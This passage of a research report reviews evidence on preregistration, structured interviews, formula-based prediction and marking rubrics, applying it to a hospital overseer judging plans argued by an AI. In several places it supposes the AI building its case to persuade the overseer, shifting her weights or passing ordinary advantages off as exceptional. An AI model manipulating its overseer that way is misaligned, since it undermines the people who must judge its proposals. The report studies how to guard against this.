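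*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, each of which had earned a badge or a prize for preregistration, with similar studies from the same year that were not preregistered. It left out Registered Reports to isolate the effect of the plan. The shares of positive results were almost identical, 69 per cent with preregistration and 68 per cent without, although the researchers had expected fewer in the preregistered studies. Average effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

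This is weaker evidence of "no effect" than the matching percentages suggest. The 99 per cent confidence interval, converted roughly back into percentages, puts the preregistered share anywhere from about 55 to 79 per cent. Van den Akker and colleagues also had to count results differently in the two groups. For the preregistered studies, they used the results for the registered hypotheses. The other studies often did not state their hypotheses clearly, so for those they counted nearly every result that was not a check or an exploratory test. Preregistered studies were also larger (a median of 216 participants against 116), and larger studies detect real effects more often, which could hide a fall in false positives. Adjusting for sample size made no difference, but they acknowledge that the adjustment was crude.

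Researchers who preregister may be more careful to begin with, which should have made preregistration look better than it is, so the lack of a difference is rather telling. A 2025 conference abstract from the same group, *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, repeats the conclusion that preregistration did not appear to prevent p-hacking, but it uses the same 193 pairs, so it adds no independent support.

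*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a test of whether Registered Reports produce dull research, as some skeptics worry. In the test, 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 standard papers on similar topics. They saw no difference in novelty or creativity, and judged the Registered Reports much more rigorous.

### Economics, with and without a detailed plan

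Brodeur and colleagues could separate registration alone from registration with a detailed plan, because economists do both. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted 83 articles as preregistered, meaning the authors had registered the trial before it ended. Of these, 44 had a pre-analysis plan and 39 did not.

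One of their methods, the caliper test, looks at results close to the threshold for significance. An estimate is significant at the 5 per cent level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Results have no natural reason to cluster just above 1.96, so a surplus there suggests that researchers nudged them over the threshold or that journals preferred them. Results from preregistered trials were only 2 percentage points less likely to fall just above the threshold than results from other trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A separate estimate of publication bias also showed little difference. A significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one if the trial was preregistered, and 1.67 times if it was not.

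Among the preregistered trials, having a pre-analysis plan did seem to matter. Results from trials with a plan were about 10 percentage points less likely to fall just above the threshold for statistical significance than results from trials without one. Estimated publication bias was 1.38 with a plan and 2.09 without.

This result needs caution because nobody assigned economists to write plans, so those who did may differ in other ways. The advantage appeared at the 5 per cent threshold but not at the 10 per cent one. Trials with a plan also did better than registered trials without one, but not significantly better than unregistered trials. If plans reduced p-hacking, we would expect trials with plans to do better than unregistered trials too. Registration seems unlikely to make researchers hack more, so part of the gap between registered trials with and without plans probably reflects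 who registers without a plan, and why. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that selection could explain the gap.

They also warn that the correlation might not survive if journals made plans compulsory. At present, the economists who write a detailed plan mostly do so because they want one. Others, if forced, could write a plan that satisfies the editor but commits them to nothing.

Brodeur and colleagues label the comparison of plans exploratory because it was not in the plan they had posted for their own study. They also call the whole study exploratory, because they cannot prove that they posted their plan before they analysed anything.

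Brodeur and colleagues read the registrations and found that about a third of the results in preregistered articles concerned unregistered outcomes. Vague registrations were common, and some were so broad that almost anything would have fitted them. The study found no clear evidence that specific registrations were associated with less p-hacking than vague ones, but with only 83 articles to compare, it could easily have missed a difference.

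### Plans that researchers did not follow

A plan constrains researchers only if they follow it or at least disclose when they have not. Claesen and colleagues checked whether researchers had done so in the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, between 2015 and 2017. The 23 papers had 38 plans. Eleven of the plans could not be compared with the papers, because it was unclear which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details such as a statistical model or a sample size.

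Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 departed from their plans in at least one way without fully disclosing it. Undisclosed changes were most common in the analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding participants (12 studies), where changes can make p-hacking easier. To earn the badge, authors had filled in a form that let them declare any departures.

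The count probably includes some trivial departures. One team disclosed that it had tested 81 children instead of the planned 80. A stricter reader would want to know about every such slip, but few conclusions depend on them. Several authors told Claesen and colleagues that they had left out details too obvious to mention, such as removing duplicate internet addresses from an online sample. The count is also too low in some ways, because the raters gave the authors the benefit of the doubt where the plan was vague and the paper specific. Claesen and colleagues stress that an undisclosed change is not proof of p-hacking, and that rigidly following a bad plan would be bad statistics.

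Larger samples have given similar results. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, also by van den Akker and colleagues, compared 459 preregistrations with the corresponding papers. Researchers had dropped at least one registered hypothesis in 52 per cent of the studies, added an unregistered one in 57 per cent and reversed the direction of a prediction in 18 per cent. If they were changing hypotheses to get positive results, the added and reversed hypotheses should have been significant more often than the rest, but this was not clearly the case. In another project, covering 300 studies, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues found that researchers departed from their plans mainly in how they collected data, whom they excluded and which statistical models they used, and kept more closely to their definitions of the variables.

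Undisclosed departures from preregistered plans also occur outside psychology. Claesen and colleagues cite work by Ofosu and Posner on 93 pre-analysis plans in economics and political science. In 18 per cent of the papers, researchers tested hypotheses that were not in the plan, and in 82 per cent of those cases they did not disclose it. In medicine, a version of this problem is called outcome switching. Practice may be improving, since a review of gambling research by Heirene and colleagues found that between 2017 and 2020 plans became more specific and researchers followed them more closely. Even so, 65 per cent of the 20 studies in that review had undisclosed departures.

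### A paper about rigour

An embarrassing case came in 2024, when *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a 2023 paper by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues. Four laboratories had tried to replicate 16 of their own new findings and reported that 86 per cent of the attempts succeeded, which they credited to rigorous practices, including preregistration and large samples. One of the authors was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration and created the badges that journals award for it.

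The journal retracted the paper partly because the researchers had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind its main claim, although they had stated in the article that they had. Another reason given in the retraction notice is that people who already knew the data chose outcomes and analyses. Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, had found that the project originally set out to test whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink. The results did not support that idea, and the researchers moved most of that analysis to a supplement and wrote about replicability instead.

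Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, reviewed the case for the journal. She looked for the preregistrations that the paper claimed for its pilot studies and found only a handful. She also notes that two reviewers of the original manuscript had complained about how little it disclosed about the pilots. The journal therefore had a warning before publication, and the plans were in a public archive, but the claim stood until outsiders compared the paper with the archive.

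The retraction does not mean that the 16 findings were false or that preregistration is useless. Even without the retraction, the study could not have shown that preregistration helps, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working without it. In a comment on Hullman's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman observed that a great many published papers share the same faults, and that this one was held to a higher standard. That seems right, and the higher standard seems fair for a paper about rigour.

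### Can a plan make up for a weak theory?

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model closely matches the theory behind it, and that fixing the model in advance does nothing to improve the match. Suppose a psychologist holds that red walls make people work faster because red signals danger. She preregisters the prediction, tests it as planned and gets a significant result. But the danger theory could as easily have predicted slower work, since frightened people are distracted. Her result may be good evidence that people work faster near red walls and still tell us almost nothing about whether the danger theory is right.

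Advocates also make a softer claim, that writing a plan pushes people to think harder. Szollosi and colleagues see little reason to expect better theories from this. In the 193 pairs of psychology studies, 55 per cent of the preregistered studies based their sample size on a power analysis (a calculation of how many participants are needed to detect an effect), compared with 23 per cent of the others. This offers some support for a modest version of the claim, but it concerns statistical planning rather than theory, and careful people may simply be more inclined to preregister. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (2022) makes a related complaint, that a field could make all its findings replicable and still have only disconnected results.

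Nosek and colleagues argue in *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile* (2019) that preregistration separates planned analyses from unplanned ones, so that readers can judge how much confidence a result deserves. This argument does not depend on preregistration producing theories. Gelman reports that defenders answer critics similarly, by calling preregistration a specific tool for specific problems. He accepts this, but fears that people have sometimes promoted scientific reform as a set of steps that lead to solid science, which is the promise that critics are really attacking.

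*The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* (Lakens, 2019) gives the most useful account of what preregistration is for. It uses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Preregistration lets other people see how severe a test was, but it does not make the test severe.

Readers need to know whether a test was planned, because a planned test and one picked from many can look identical in print but provide very different evidence. Suppose a real effect would produce a significant result 80 per cent of the time, and a false claim would produce one 5 per cent of the time. A single planned test is then 16 times as likely to give a significant result when the claim is true as when it is false. A researcher who would have reported any of 20 independent analyses gets at least one significant result 64 per cent of the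 time when the claim is false. Even if she always got one when the claim was true, her success would be only about 1.6 times as likely if the claim is true, which is very weak evidence.

Lakens's account is compatible with much of what Szollosi and colleagues say. Preregistering a plan to test a bad theory lets readers see the plan but doesn't make it a good one. The same is true of an overseer's criteria. If the hospital measures "safety" by counting the pages on risk in each plan, fixing that measure in advance will only ensure that the overseer applies it consistently.

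### What an overseer would have to copy

An overseer who writes down only "safety, cost and speed" is roughly like the economist who registers "health outcomes", because almost any argument the AI makes can later count under one of the three headings. The scoring levels narrow the criteria, as "incidence of cardiac arrest" narrows the outcome a trial measures.

People also appear to keep to vague criteria more often than to specific ones. In the trials that Brodeur and colleagues studied, 74 per cent of results used a registered outcome when the registration was vague, compared with 68 per cent when it was specific. If a hospital audits its overseers by counting how often they depart from their rubrics, it will tend to reward those who wrote the vaguest ones.

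Someone other than the overseer also has to compare the final judgment with the original criteria. The badge-holding psychologists had a public plan, a form for declaring changes and a professional interest in looking transparent, yet nearly all of them left some changes undeclared. This need not have been dishonest. People who have worked on a project for a year may no longer remember which decisions they made at the start, and an overseer who has spent an afternoon reading an AI's eloquent plan may not remember much better.

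Registered Reports suggest two further steps, although the evidence does not show which part of the format produces its effects. A colleague could criticise the rubric before anyone asks the AI for plans, which would also catch some of the forgotten criteria. The hospital could also ensure that the overseer loses nothing by rejecting a plan. A researcher whose Registered Report has been accepted gets published even if her hypothesis fails. But an overseer whose project stalls whenever she rejects a plan still has a reason to find plan B safe, whatever weights she has written down.

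An overseer may be at greater risk of being misled than a researcher, because an AI may well have built its argument for plan B to persuade the overseer, whereas nobody composed the researcher's dataset to persuade anyone. But the overseer's record is far easier to check. Claesen and colleagues needed two raters, long discussions and letters to the authors, because the plans and papers used different terms and levels of detail. A colleague would need only a few minutes to compare three weights, a page of scoring levels and a decision rule with the final score sheet.

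## Structured job interviews

An employer interviewing a job candidate is in much the same position as the hospital's overseer, because the candidate wants a favourable verdict and chooses his words to get one. In an unstructured interview, the employer asks whatever comes to mind and then forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, she decides beforehand most of what she will ask and how she will judge the answers. Psychologists have compared the two kinds for decades, and unlike in the police-chief experiments, they can check the judgments against how well the candidates later did the job.

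### What the employer settles beforehand

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman designed an early structured interview for the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit an overall rating, which predicted success poorly. Kahneman had them score six attributes separately instead, including punctuality, sociability and energy. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) reports that a simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive verdict after an unstructured interview.

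Employers who use the full method put the same questions to every candidate in the same order, score the answers on scales they wrote in advance, and combine the scores by a rule. Each part limits a different way of reaching a changed verdict:

| What the employer fixes | What it prevents or limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and their order | Fishing for answers that confirm a first impression (score shift); raising a new topic for one candidate only (weight shift) | How the interviewer reads the answers |
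| Rating scales | Generous or harsh readings of the same answer (score shift) | Answers that fall between two levels |
| A separate score for each quality | Letting one impressive answer lift every score (score shift) | How much each quality counts |
| A formula for combining the scores | Changes to the weights (weight shift); unnoticed departures from the total (override) | The scores themselves |

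Only the formula directly addresses weight shifts and overrides, and it is the part practitioners like least. In a 1987 survey of people who assess individual candidates, 2 per cent used purely mechanical methods, and nearly half combined statistics with holistic judgment.

The hospital's overseer could easily use fixed questions too. She could ask the AI the same questions about both plans, such as what happens to the patient records if the new software fails on its first day, instead of reading whatever case it makes for each. This would stop the AI from deciding which topics get the most space.

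### How well interviews predict performance

Researchers judge an interview by its validity, the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance. A validity of 0 means the ratings don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) estimated validity at .51 for structured interviews and .38 for unstructured ones, and the field used these figures for two decades. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lowered them to .42 and .19.

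None of these is a raw correlation. Researchers correct the raw figure upwards twice:

| | Raw correlation | Corrected for noisy performance ratings | Also corrected for range restriction (the 1998 figure) | Revised estimate, with newer studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | .28 | .37 | .51 | .42 |
| Unstructured | .21 | .27 | .38 | .19 |

The first correction accounts for supervisors often rating the same worker differently, which hides part of any real relationship. The second accounts for range restriction. If an employer hires only the candidates who interview well, researchers never find out how the others would have done, and the correlation among the new employees looks weaker than it would in the whole pool. Correcting for this requires knowing how much more the scores varied among all applicants than among those hired. Only 14 of the 245 studies behind the 1998 figures reported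 this ratio. The applicants' scores in those studies were on average 1.47 times as spread out as those of the people hired, and the researchers applied that factor to every study.

Sackett and colleagues object that researchers in studies of this kind often interview current employees, who were hired by some other method. Hiring by one method barely narrows the spread of scores on another, so the right correction for such studies is usually below 10 per cent. The older analysis had raised its figure for structured interviews by 38 per cent. Nobody had recorded how many of the older studies used current employees, so Sackett and colleagues dropped this correction for all of them. They then averaged the result with that of a newer collection of studies, in which they could apply the correction to applicants only.

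The steep fall for unstructured interviews comes mostly from these newer studies. Without the second correction, the older studies give .37 for structured interviews and .27 for unstructured ones, so the gap between them hardly changes. The newer studies give .45 and .18. The newer figure for unstructured interviews deserves more trust because it comes from 23 studies with 2,594 people, while the older one comes from nine studies with 531.

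The revision remains controversial. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considered what the new figures mean for employers. Other researchers objected that leaving out the correction for current employees was a subjective choice that makes the estimates too low. They were mainly defending tests of mental ability, whose validity had fallen from .51 to .31. The dispute matters less for interviews. With the largest corrections Sackett and colleagues considered plausible, structured interviews had a validity of .48 and unstructured ones .22.

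The gap between the two correlations does not measure how much fixing the standard beforehand helps. The data on the two kinds of interview mostly come from different studies in different firms, and a structured interview changes several things at once. Both correlations are also modest. A correlation of .42 accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in job performance, and .19 for about 4 per cent.

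### Interviews that made predictions worse

A weak interview might seem harmless, since the employer can simply give it little weight. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, tested this with 76 students, who each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for a particular semester. Before predicting, they learned the student's earlier average and heard that it was the best statistical predictor. Most of them also made a prediction about a second student whom they had not interviewed. In a further experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual grades:

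| | Conducted the interview | Watched a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions after an interview | .31 | .28 |
| Predictions without an interview | .61 | .26 |
| Earlier average used alone | .65 | .37 |

Students who conducted interviews predicted much better without them, and would have done as well or better by copying a number they already had. Dana and colleagues attribute this to dilution, the tendency of irrelevant information to weaken people's use of good information. After twenty-minute interviews, the students apparently gave less weight to the information they knew mattered most, which this report calls a weight shift. Dana and colleagues inferred the shift from the loss of accuracy and did not ask the students for their weights.

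In one condition, interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and after a break the interviewee secretly stopped answering truthfully. Instead, the interviewee answered yes if the last two words of the question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. The interviews went on as normal. Interviewers who received these answers rated the value of the information at 3.31 on a scale that ended at 4, compared with 3.00 among those who received truthful answers throughout, a difference that could be due to chance. In the experiment with recordings, students were told after watching that half of the interviews were random, and had to guess which kind they had seen. Only 13 of the 32 who had watched a random interview recognised it.

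Dana and colleagues call this sensemaking. Their example is a real job candidate who arrived 25 minutes late because she had the wrong starting time. She thought she was early, and she got the job. One interviewer later praised her composure, although the same calm could have been taken for arrogance. A fixed question about why she was late would have corrected the interviewer's mistake, but a written scale for composure might not have.

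The finding may not generalise far, because the 76 interviewers were predicting only seven different semester averages. The harm also did not recur among students who watched recordings, mainly because predictions without an interview were much worse that time. *Overconfidence in personnel selection* (Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid, 2016) also says that unstructured interviews can hurt hiring decisions, and links the harm to overconfidence. An overseer seldom has anything as informative as a student's earlier grades. If she does, such as the failure rates of similar software projects, this research is a reason to write down how much they will count before she reads the AI's case.

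### Who should add up the scores

An interviewer can combine the scores with a formula or in her head. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls the second method "clinical" because much of the early research concerned psychologists' judgments of patients. Meehl had started the debate with a book in 1954. In the preface to its 1996 edition, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he counted 136 studies comparing the two methods, at most 5 per cent of which favoured the clinician.

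*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combines 25 samples from studies of work and education. Each study compared a formula with a human judge on the same outcome and gave the formula no information that the judge lacked. Formulas had an average validity of .44 for job performance, compared with .28 for experts. For students' grades, the average was .58 for formulas and .48 for experts. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information than the formulas used.

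The comparison favored many of the formulas because researchers had derived their weights from data on how the candidates turned out. Such weights partly fit chance patterns in one sample and predict less well in the next. Under the strictest adjustment for this, the figure for job performance falls from .44 to .40, still well above the experts'. For promotions and for academic outcomes other than grades, the formulas' advantage disappears.

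The hospital's overseer has no outcome data, so the studies in which the formula weighted every score equally matter more to her. Kuncel and colleagues list five such samples for job performance, and the equal-weight formula beat the experts in all five, by between .07 and .12. Such a rule can be as simple as adding up a test score, a grade and an interview rating (Neumann et al., 2021). Crude weights, applied consistently, therefore seem good enough to beat an expert's overall impression.

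Inconsistency also explains why a formula based on a manager's own ratings usually predicts performance better than she does. If she has rated 200 candidates, a statistician can estimate the average weight she gave each piece of information and apply those weights to the same candidates. The formula contains only her own policy, but it weights the information the same way every time. She gives extra weight to experience for one candidate and to test scores for another, and these changes usually make her predictions worse. Of all the hiring evidence, this bears most directly on weight shifts, since it suggests that changing weights from case to case is usually a mistake. But it concerns judges who were never asked to record their weights, so it does not show that recording them would stop the changes.

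Kuncel and colleagues' findings leave a role for experts. People collect information well, and someone has to score the answers before a formula can add them up.

### Delaying intuition

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony tried to carry the lessons of the structured interview over to business decisions without the formula. They call their method the Mediating Assessments Protocol. The example in MIT Sloan Management Review is a board that is considering whether to buy another company:

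1. Before the investigation, the company lists a handful of assessments that matter to the decision, such as expected savings or the quality of the target's managers.
2. The team investigating the deal writes one chapter on each, and ends it with a rating of how strongly that chapter's evidence favours the deal, "leaving aside how important this topic is to the overall decision".
3. The board takes the chapters in order. Members consider each proposed rating first individually and then together, and accept or change it.
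4. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until the board has rated every chapter.
5. The board looks at all the ratings side by side, discusses the deal as a whole and votes.

The second step explicitly separates a topic's score from its weight, which makes it hard for enthusiasm about one topic to influence the rating of another. A venture capital firm that adopted the method went further. It rates the founders of a new company by comparing them with dozens of founders it already knows, and it bans any summary of the case for investing until its committee has seen all the ratings. An overseer could combine this with blinding by telling the AI to address safety, cost and speed separately, without an overall recommendation.

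The protocol doesn't set weights for the ratings or rules for overriding them. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against giving the assessments explicit weights, because executives reject methods that leave no room for intuition. Some topics can be make-or-break, and the board should consider those first. Otherwise, its members may weigh the ratings as they like at the end. In a Washington Post interview carried by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said the protocol's purpose was "to delay intuition".

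The formula studies suggest that the final vote, even when delayed, will lose some of the accuracy gained from the separate ratings. The army data are more encouraging. The intuitive rating that interviewers gave after the six scores was also a useful predictor, and combining it with the average of the scores gave the best predictions. But that combination used intuition alongside the average, and a board that follows the protocol may let intuition replace the ratings entirely. There is little direct evidence on the protocol. Members of the venture capital firm believe it saved time and improved several investments, but they expect any measurable effect to take years.

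The timing matters more for an overseer than for a board, because she weighs the ratings after reading everything the AI wrote. Nothing in the protocol would stop her from deciding at that point that speed matters most after all, but she would at least have to do so with her already settled ratings in front of her.

### The broken leg

The best argument for allowing overrides comes from Meehl himself. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Nobody should stick with the formula, because it was built from facts that matter in general, and a rare fact can be decisive in one case. In the hospital example, the equivalent might be learning that the company behind plan A went bankrupt this morning.

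Meehl replied that if people were good at spotting broken legs that formulas miss, they would predict better than formulas, and they do not. Dana and colleagues point out that this comparison weights every error equally, whereas an employer may care far more about avoiding one disastrous hire than about avoiding several mediocre ones.

Suppose the hospital uses a formula to judge 100 plans and gets 11 wrong. Ten of the mistakes cost $10,000 each, and the other costs $1 million because of a danger that none of the criteria covered. An overseer who can override the formula might catch the dangerous plan but also wrongly reverse 15 correct decisions, at $10,000 each. She would then make 25 mistakes instead of 11, but the hospital would lose $250,000 instead of $1.1 million. In this example, overrides save money on average as long as she has more than a 15 per cent chance of spotting the dangerous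 plan.

It is doubtful that overseers are that good at spotting the rare facts that justify overriding a formula. The experts in the formula studies often had extra information that could have included such facts, and they still predicted less accurately than the formula. Research on judges' departures from their own average weights finds that these departures contain little or no insight a formula would have missed. This is good evidence that people depart from a consistent rule too often, but most of it comes from judges who had no formula in front of them, not people who saw a formula's answer and rejected it. It also measures average accuracy, so it is weak evidence about rare disasters.

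Banning overrides may lead people to refuse to use the formula at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, let participants choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. How much they could modify the forecasts made little difference to whether they chose the algorithm.

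Kuncel and colleagues suggest something similar as an idea for research: experts would start from the formula's result, make limited adjustments and record their reasons. If the hospital let its overseer move one plan's total by up to 0.2 points, she could approve plan B, which trails by 0.1, but not a plan that trails by a full point. She could then override the formula only when the scores are close, and so give little reason to prefer either plan. However, a persuasive argument could still decide every close case.

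A cap on adjustments doesn't help with a real "broken leg", a decisive fact the formula leaves out, which calls for setting the total aside. The protocol lets the board stop early if it finds a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud, which outsiders can check and which ends the deal. An overseer could similarly let a newly discovered danger block a plan at once, but ask a second person to confirm any fact that would justify approving a plan the formula had rejected. This assumes that wrongly approving a plan does more damage than wrongly rejecting one, which is plausible for hospital software but not for everything. The second person's check also guards against the AI, which can present any number of ordinary advantages as exceptional.

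### Candidates seldom dispute the job description

All of this evidence is limited as a guide to AI oversight, because job candidates try to look good on the employer's criteria but rarely argue that the criteria are wrong. A man who is often late may claim to be punctual, or steer the conversation towards his energy, but he is unlikely to argue that the army should care less about punctuality. There are exceptions, such as an applicant for chief executive who argues that the company needs a different kind of leader. An AI's case for plan B may contain that sort of argument throughout, since the consequences of a year's delay are a reason to care about speed.

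The research is therefore most relevant to scoring, where a candidate's charm influences judges much as an AI's fluency might, and to how judges combine scores when nobody is trying to change their weights. Interview studies were not designed to test whether a formula or a delayed verdict would hold up against a well-argued attack on the criteria.

The hospital also lacks the feedback that makes hiring research possible. An employer who fills the same job a hundred times can check later which questions predicted good work and drop the rest. The overseer will probably choose a new records system only once. She will see how the chosen plan turned out but not how the other would have done, so she cannot learn from experience whether her weights were right.

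## Rubrics in teaching and their limits

Like the hospital's overseer, teachers who mark essays see no later event that shows whether their judgment was right. Universities have tried to make up for this by asking markers to state their standards in advance. *Mark My Words*, a paper on marking in universities, quotes a British code of practice that presents clear guidance on assessment as a way to reduce inconsistent marking and the perception of unfairness. Some institutions have made rubrics or similar schemes compulsory, as Sadler (2009) notes in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*. Rubrics may reduce at least one kind of bias, but a marker can fill one in to match a judgment she has already made, and an essay can meet every criterion and still be poor.

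### Analytic and holistic rubrics

Suppose a history teacher asks her pupils why the Great Fire of London spread so far in 1666. Before she reads any essays, she writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | 3 points | 6 points | 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | Several errors | Minor slips | No errors |
| Explanation | 0.4 | Names one cause | Names several causes | Names several causes, with evidence for each |
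| Organisation | 0.2 | Hard to follow | Mostly clear | Clear throughout |

This is an analytic rubric: the marker scores each criterion separately and then combines the scores, usually with a formula. A holistic rubric has one description for each grade and no separate scores. For the top grade, the teacher might write "explains accurately and clearly why the fire spread, with good evidence". She would give each essay the grade whose description fits it best.

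An analytic rubric fixes the criteria, scoring levels, weights and decision rule. A holistic rubric leaves the weights open, so a teacher could give more weight to accuracy in one essay and to organisation in the next without breaking any rule. The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) says that analytic rubrics are often more accurate for judging individual students, while holistic ones are thought to be easier and cheaper for large-scale tests.

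The rubrics teachers use vary a great deal. *A systematic review of rubric types* (Ellison, 2026) examined 63 studies from higher education, only 39 of which described their rubrics fully enough to classify. Of those 39 rubrics, 24 combined the scores without weights and 8 with them. Adding up unweighted scores gives every criterion the same importance, so leaving out weights is also a choice about how much each criterion counts. Only 12 of the 39 rubrics had been checked for quality.

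### Quinn's experiment on racial bias

*Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation* (Quinn, 2020) tested whether clearer criteria reduce bias. In an online survey, 1,549 American teachers each read a short handwritten story, supposedly by a second-grade boy describing his weekend. Each teacher read one of two versions, chosen at random, which differed only in the name of the boy's brother. The name Dashawn suggested that the boy was Black, and the name Connor suggested that he was white.

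Teachers first rated the story on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what counted. On the next screen, they rated it again with a rubric about a single quality, how well the writer recounts an event. Its four levels ran from "fails to recount an event" to "provides a well-elaborated recount". The table shows how many teachers rated the story at or above grade level, and how many chose one of the rubric's top two levels:

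| | Black author | White author | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-level scale | 30.6% | 35.3% | 4.7 |
| Rubric | 36.4% | 37.0% | 0.6 |

In exploratory analyses, the gap on the vague scale was about 8 points among white teachers and 7 among women, while teachers of colour and men showed no clear bias. Quinn also found no relation between the teachers' measured racial attitudes and the bias in their grades. If that is right, a school could not find its biased markers by testing attitudes, and would do better to change how everyone marks.

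The result is less secure than the table suggests. With roughly 775 teachers per version, each gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 4.7-point gap is only just significant, and the rubric gap could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points in favour of the white author to 4 points in favour of the Black one. Among female teachers, the rubric gap was still 3 points, though not significant. As with the police-chief experiment, the sound test is whether the gap changed between the two ratings. Quinn's design suits this test better, because each teacher gave both.

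Quinn (2021) adds in the magazine *Education Next* that the two scales differed in length, which might have affected how much bias the experiment could detect. The experiment used one simple story, and teachers marked it without time pressure. Teachers may also treat pupils differently when they know them.

Quinn put the rubric second so that its criteria could not influence the first rating. Every teacher had therefore read and graded the story before seeing the rubric, and the experiment did not test pre-commitment by the marker. More encouragingly, it suggests that criteria written by someone else can help even after the marker has read the work. But teachers may also have judged more carefully the second time, with or without a rubric.

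The experiment also cannot show how the bias arose. On the vague scale, a teacher might have counted spelling more heavily against Dashawn's brother (a weight shift) or judged the same spelling to be worse (a score shift). The rubric left little room for either, because it covered only one quality and described each level. But it also ignored everything else a teacher might value in a child's story, so a rubric like this can treat pupils equally and still measure the wrong thing.

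### Agreement between markers

Researchers distinguish reliability, whether markers give the same work similar marks, from validity, whether the marks reflect the quality they are supposed to measure. If two history teachers both grade essays by length, their marks will agree almost perfectly but won't reflect the quality of the essays.

Most of the evidence in favour of rubrics concerns reliability. A 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby is the usual source for the claim that teachers mark more consistently with a rubric. Reddy and Andrade's *A review of rubric use in higher education* (2010) concluded that rubrics can help markers interpret students' work in relatively similar ways, but called for more attention to validity. It noted, in a passage quoted in Faculty Focus' *Should You Be Using Rubrics?*, that a large majority of the studies did not describe how the rubric's quality was established.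 Ellison's more recent review cites 11 studies in which rubrics improved consistency, but mostly as perceived by staff and students. Using the same form may well make markers feel more consistent.

Measured agreement can also mislead. If one teacher gives three essays 50, 60 and 70 and another gives them 70, 80 and 90, their marks correlate perfectly, though they never agree on a grade. Sadler observes that markers often agree on the overall grade but differ substantially on the separate criteria. One reason is that many combinations of scores add up to a middling total. With the Great Fire rubric, a marker who gives an essay 9 for accuracy, 3 for explanation and 9 for organisation arrives at 6.6, as does one who gives it 6, 6 and 9. They agree on the grade, although one thinks the essay names a single cause and the other thinks it names several.

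Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, went beyond agreement by writing essays whose faults they knew. They asked more than 300 students, many of them working teachers, to grade an answer to a question about economic globalisation. One essay was eloquent but did not fully address any part of the question. The other answered every part, but the researchers had inserted 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Each participant graded one essay out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one that gave only 10 points to writing mechanics. The average grades were:

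| | Fluent essay that missed the question | Correct essay with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Education students, no rubric | 79.6 | 72.8 |
| Education students, rubric | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Business students, no rubric | 67.8 | 73.1 |
| Business students, rubric | 58.4 | 59.2 |

The rubric lowered every average grade but did not improve the correct essay's standing against the fluent one. Among education students, the fluent essay's lead grew from 6.8 points to 9.5. Business students preferred the correct essay by 5.3 points without the rubric but by only 0.8 with it. These changes may be due to chance, but they give no evidence that the rubric drew attention to content. Grades also became more spread out in all four groups, so graders agreed less.

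The scores on individual criteria explain part of this. The fluent essay earned about 18 out of 25 on the criterion for answering the question, while the essay that had answered it earned 16. The fluent essay also averaged 8.7 out of 15 for citing sources, although it cited none. A reader can check for citations without any expertise, so markers most likely formed a good impression of the essay and scored the individual criteria to match.

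Almost none of the participants had been trained to use this rubric, and those who discussed it with the researchers thought it too broad. The data are also untidy, with one citation score recorded as 22 out of 15. Quinn also cites earlier research suggesting that rubrics do not make marking more reliable unless teachers learn how to use them. So we can learn little from Rezaei and Lovorn's results about well-trained markers using a detailed rubric.

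Rezaei and Lovorn acknowledge that they created an extreme case, since students who know a subject well usually write about it well too. A teacher who lets good prose raise her opinion of the content will therefore often be right by luck. An overseer cannot count on this, because an AI system can write fluently about a plan whether or not the plan is good.

### Sadler's case against preset criteria

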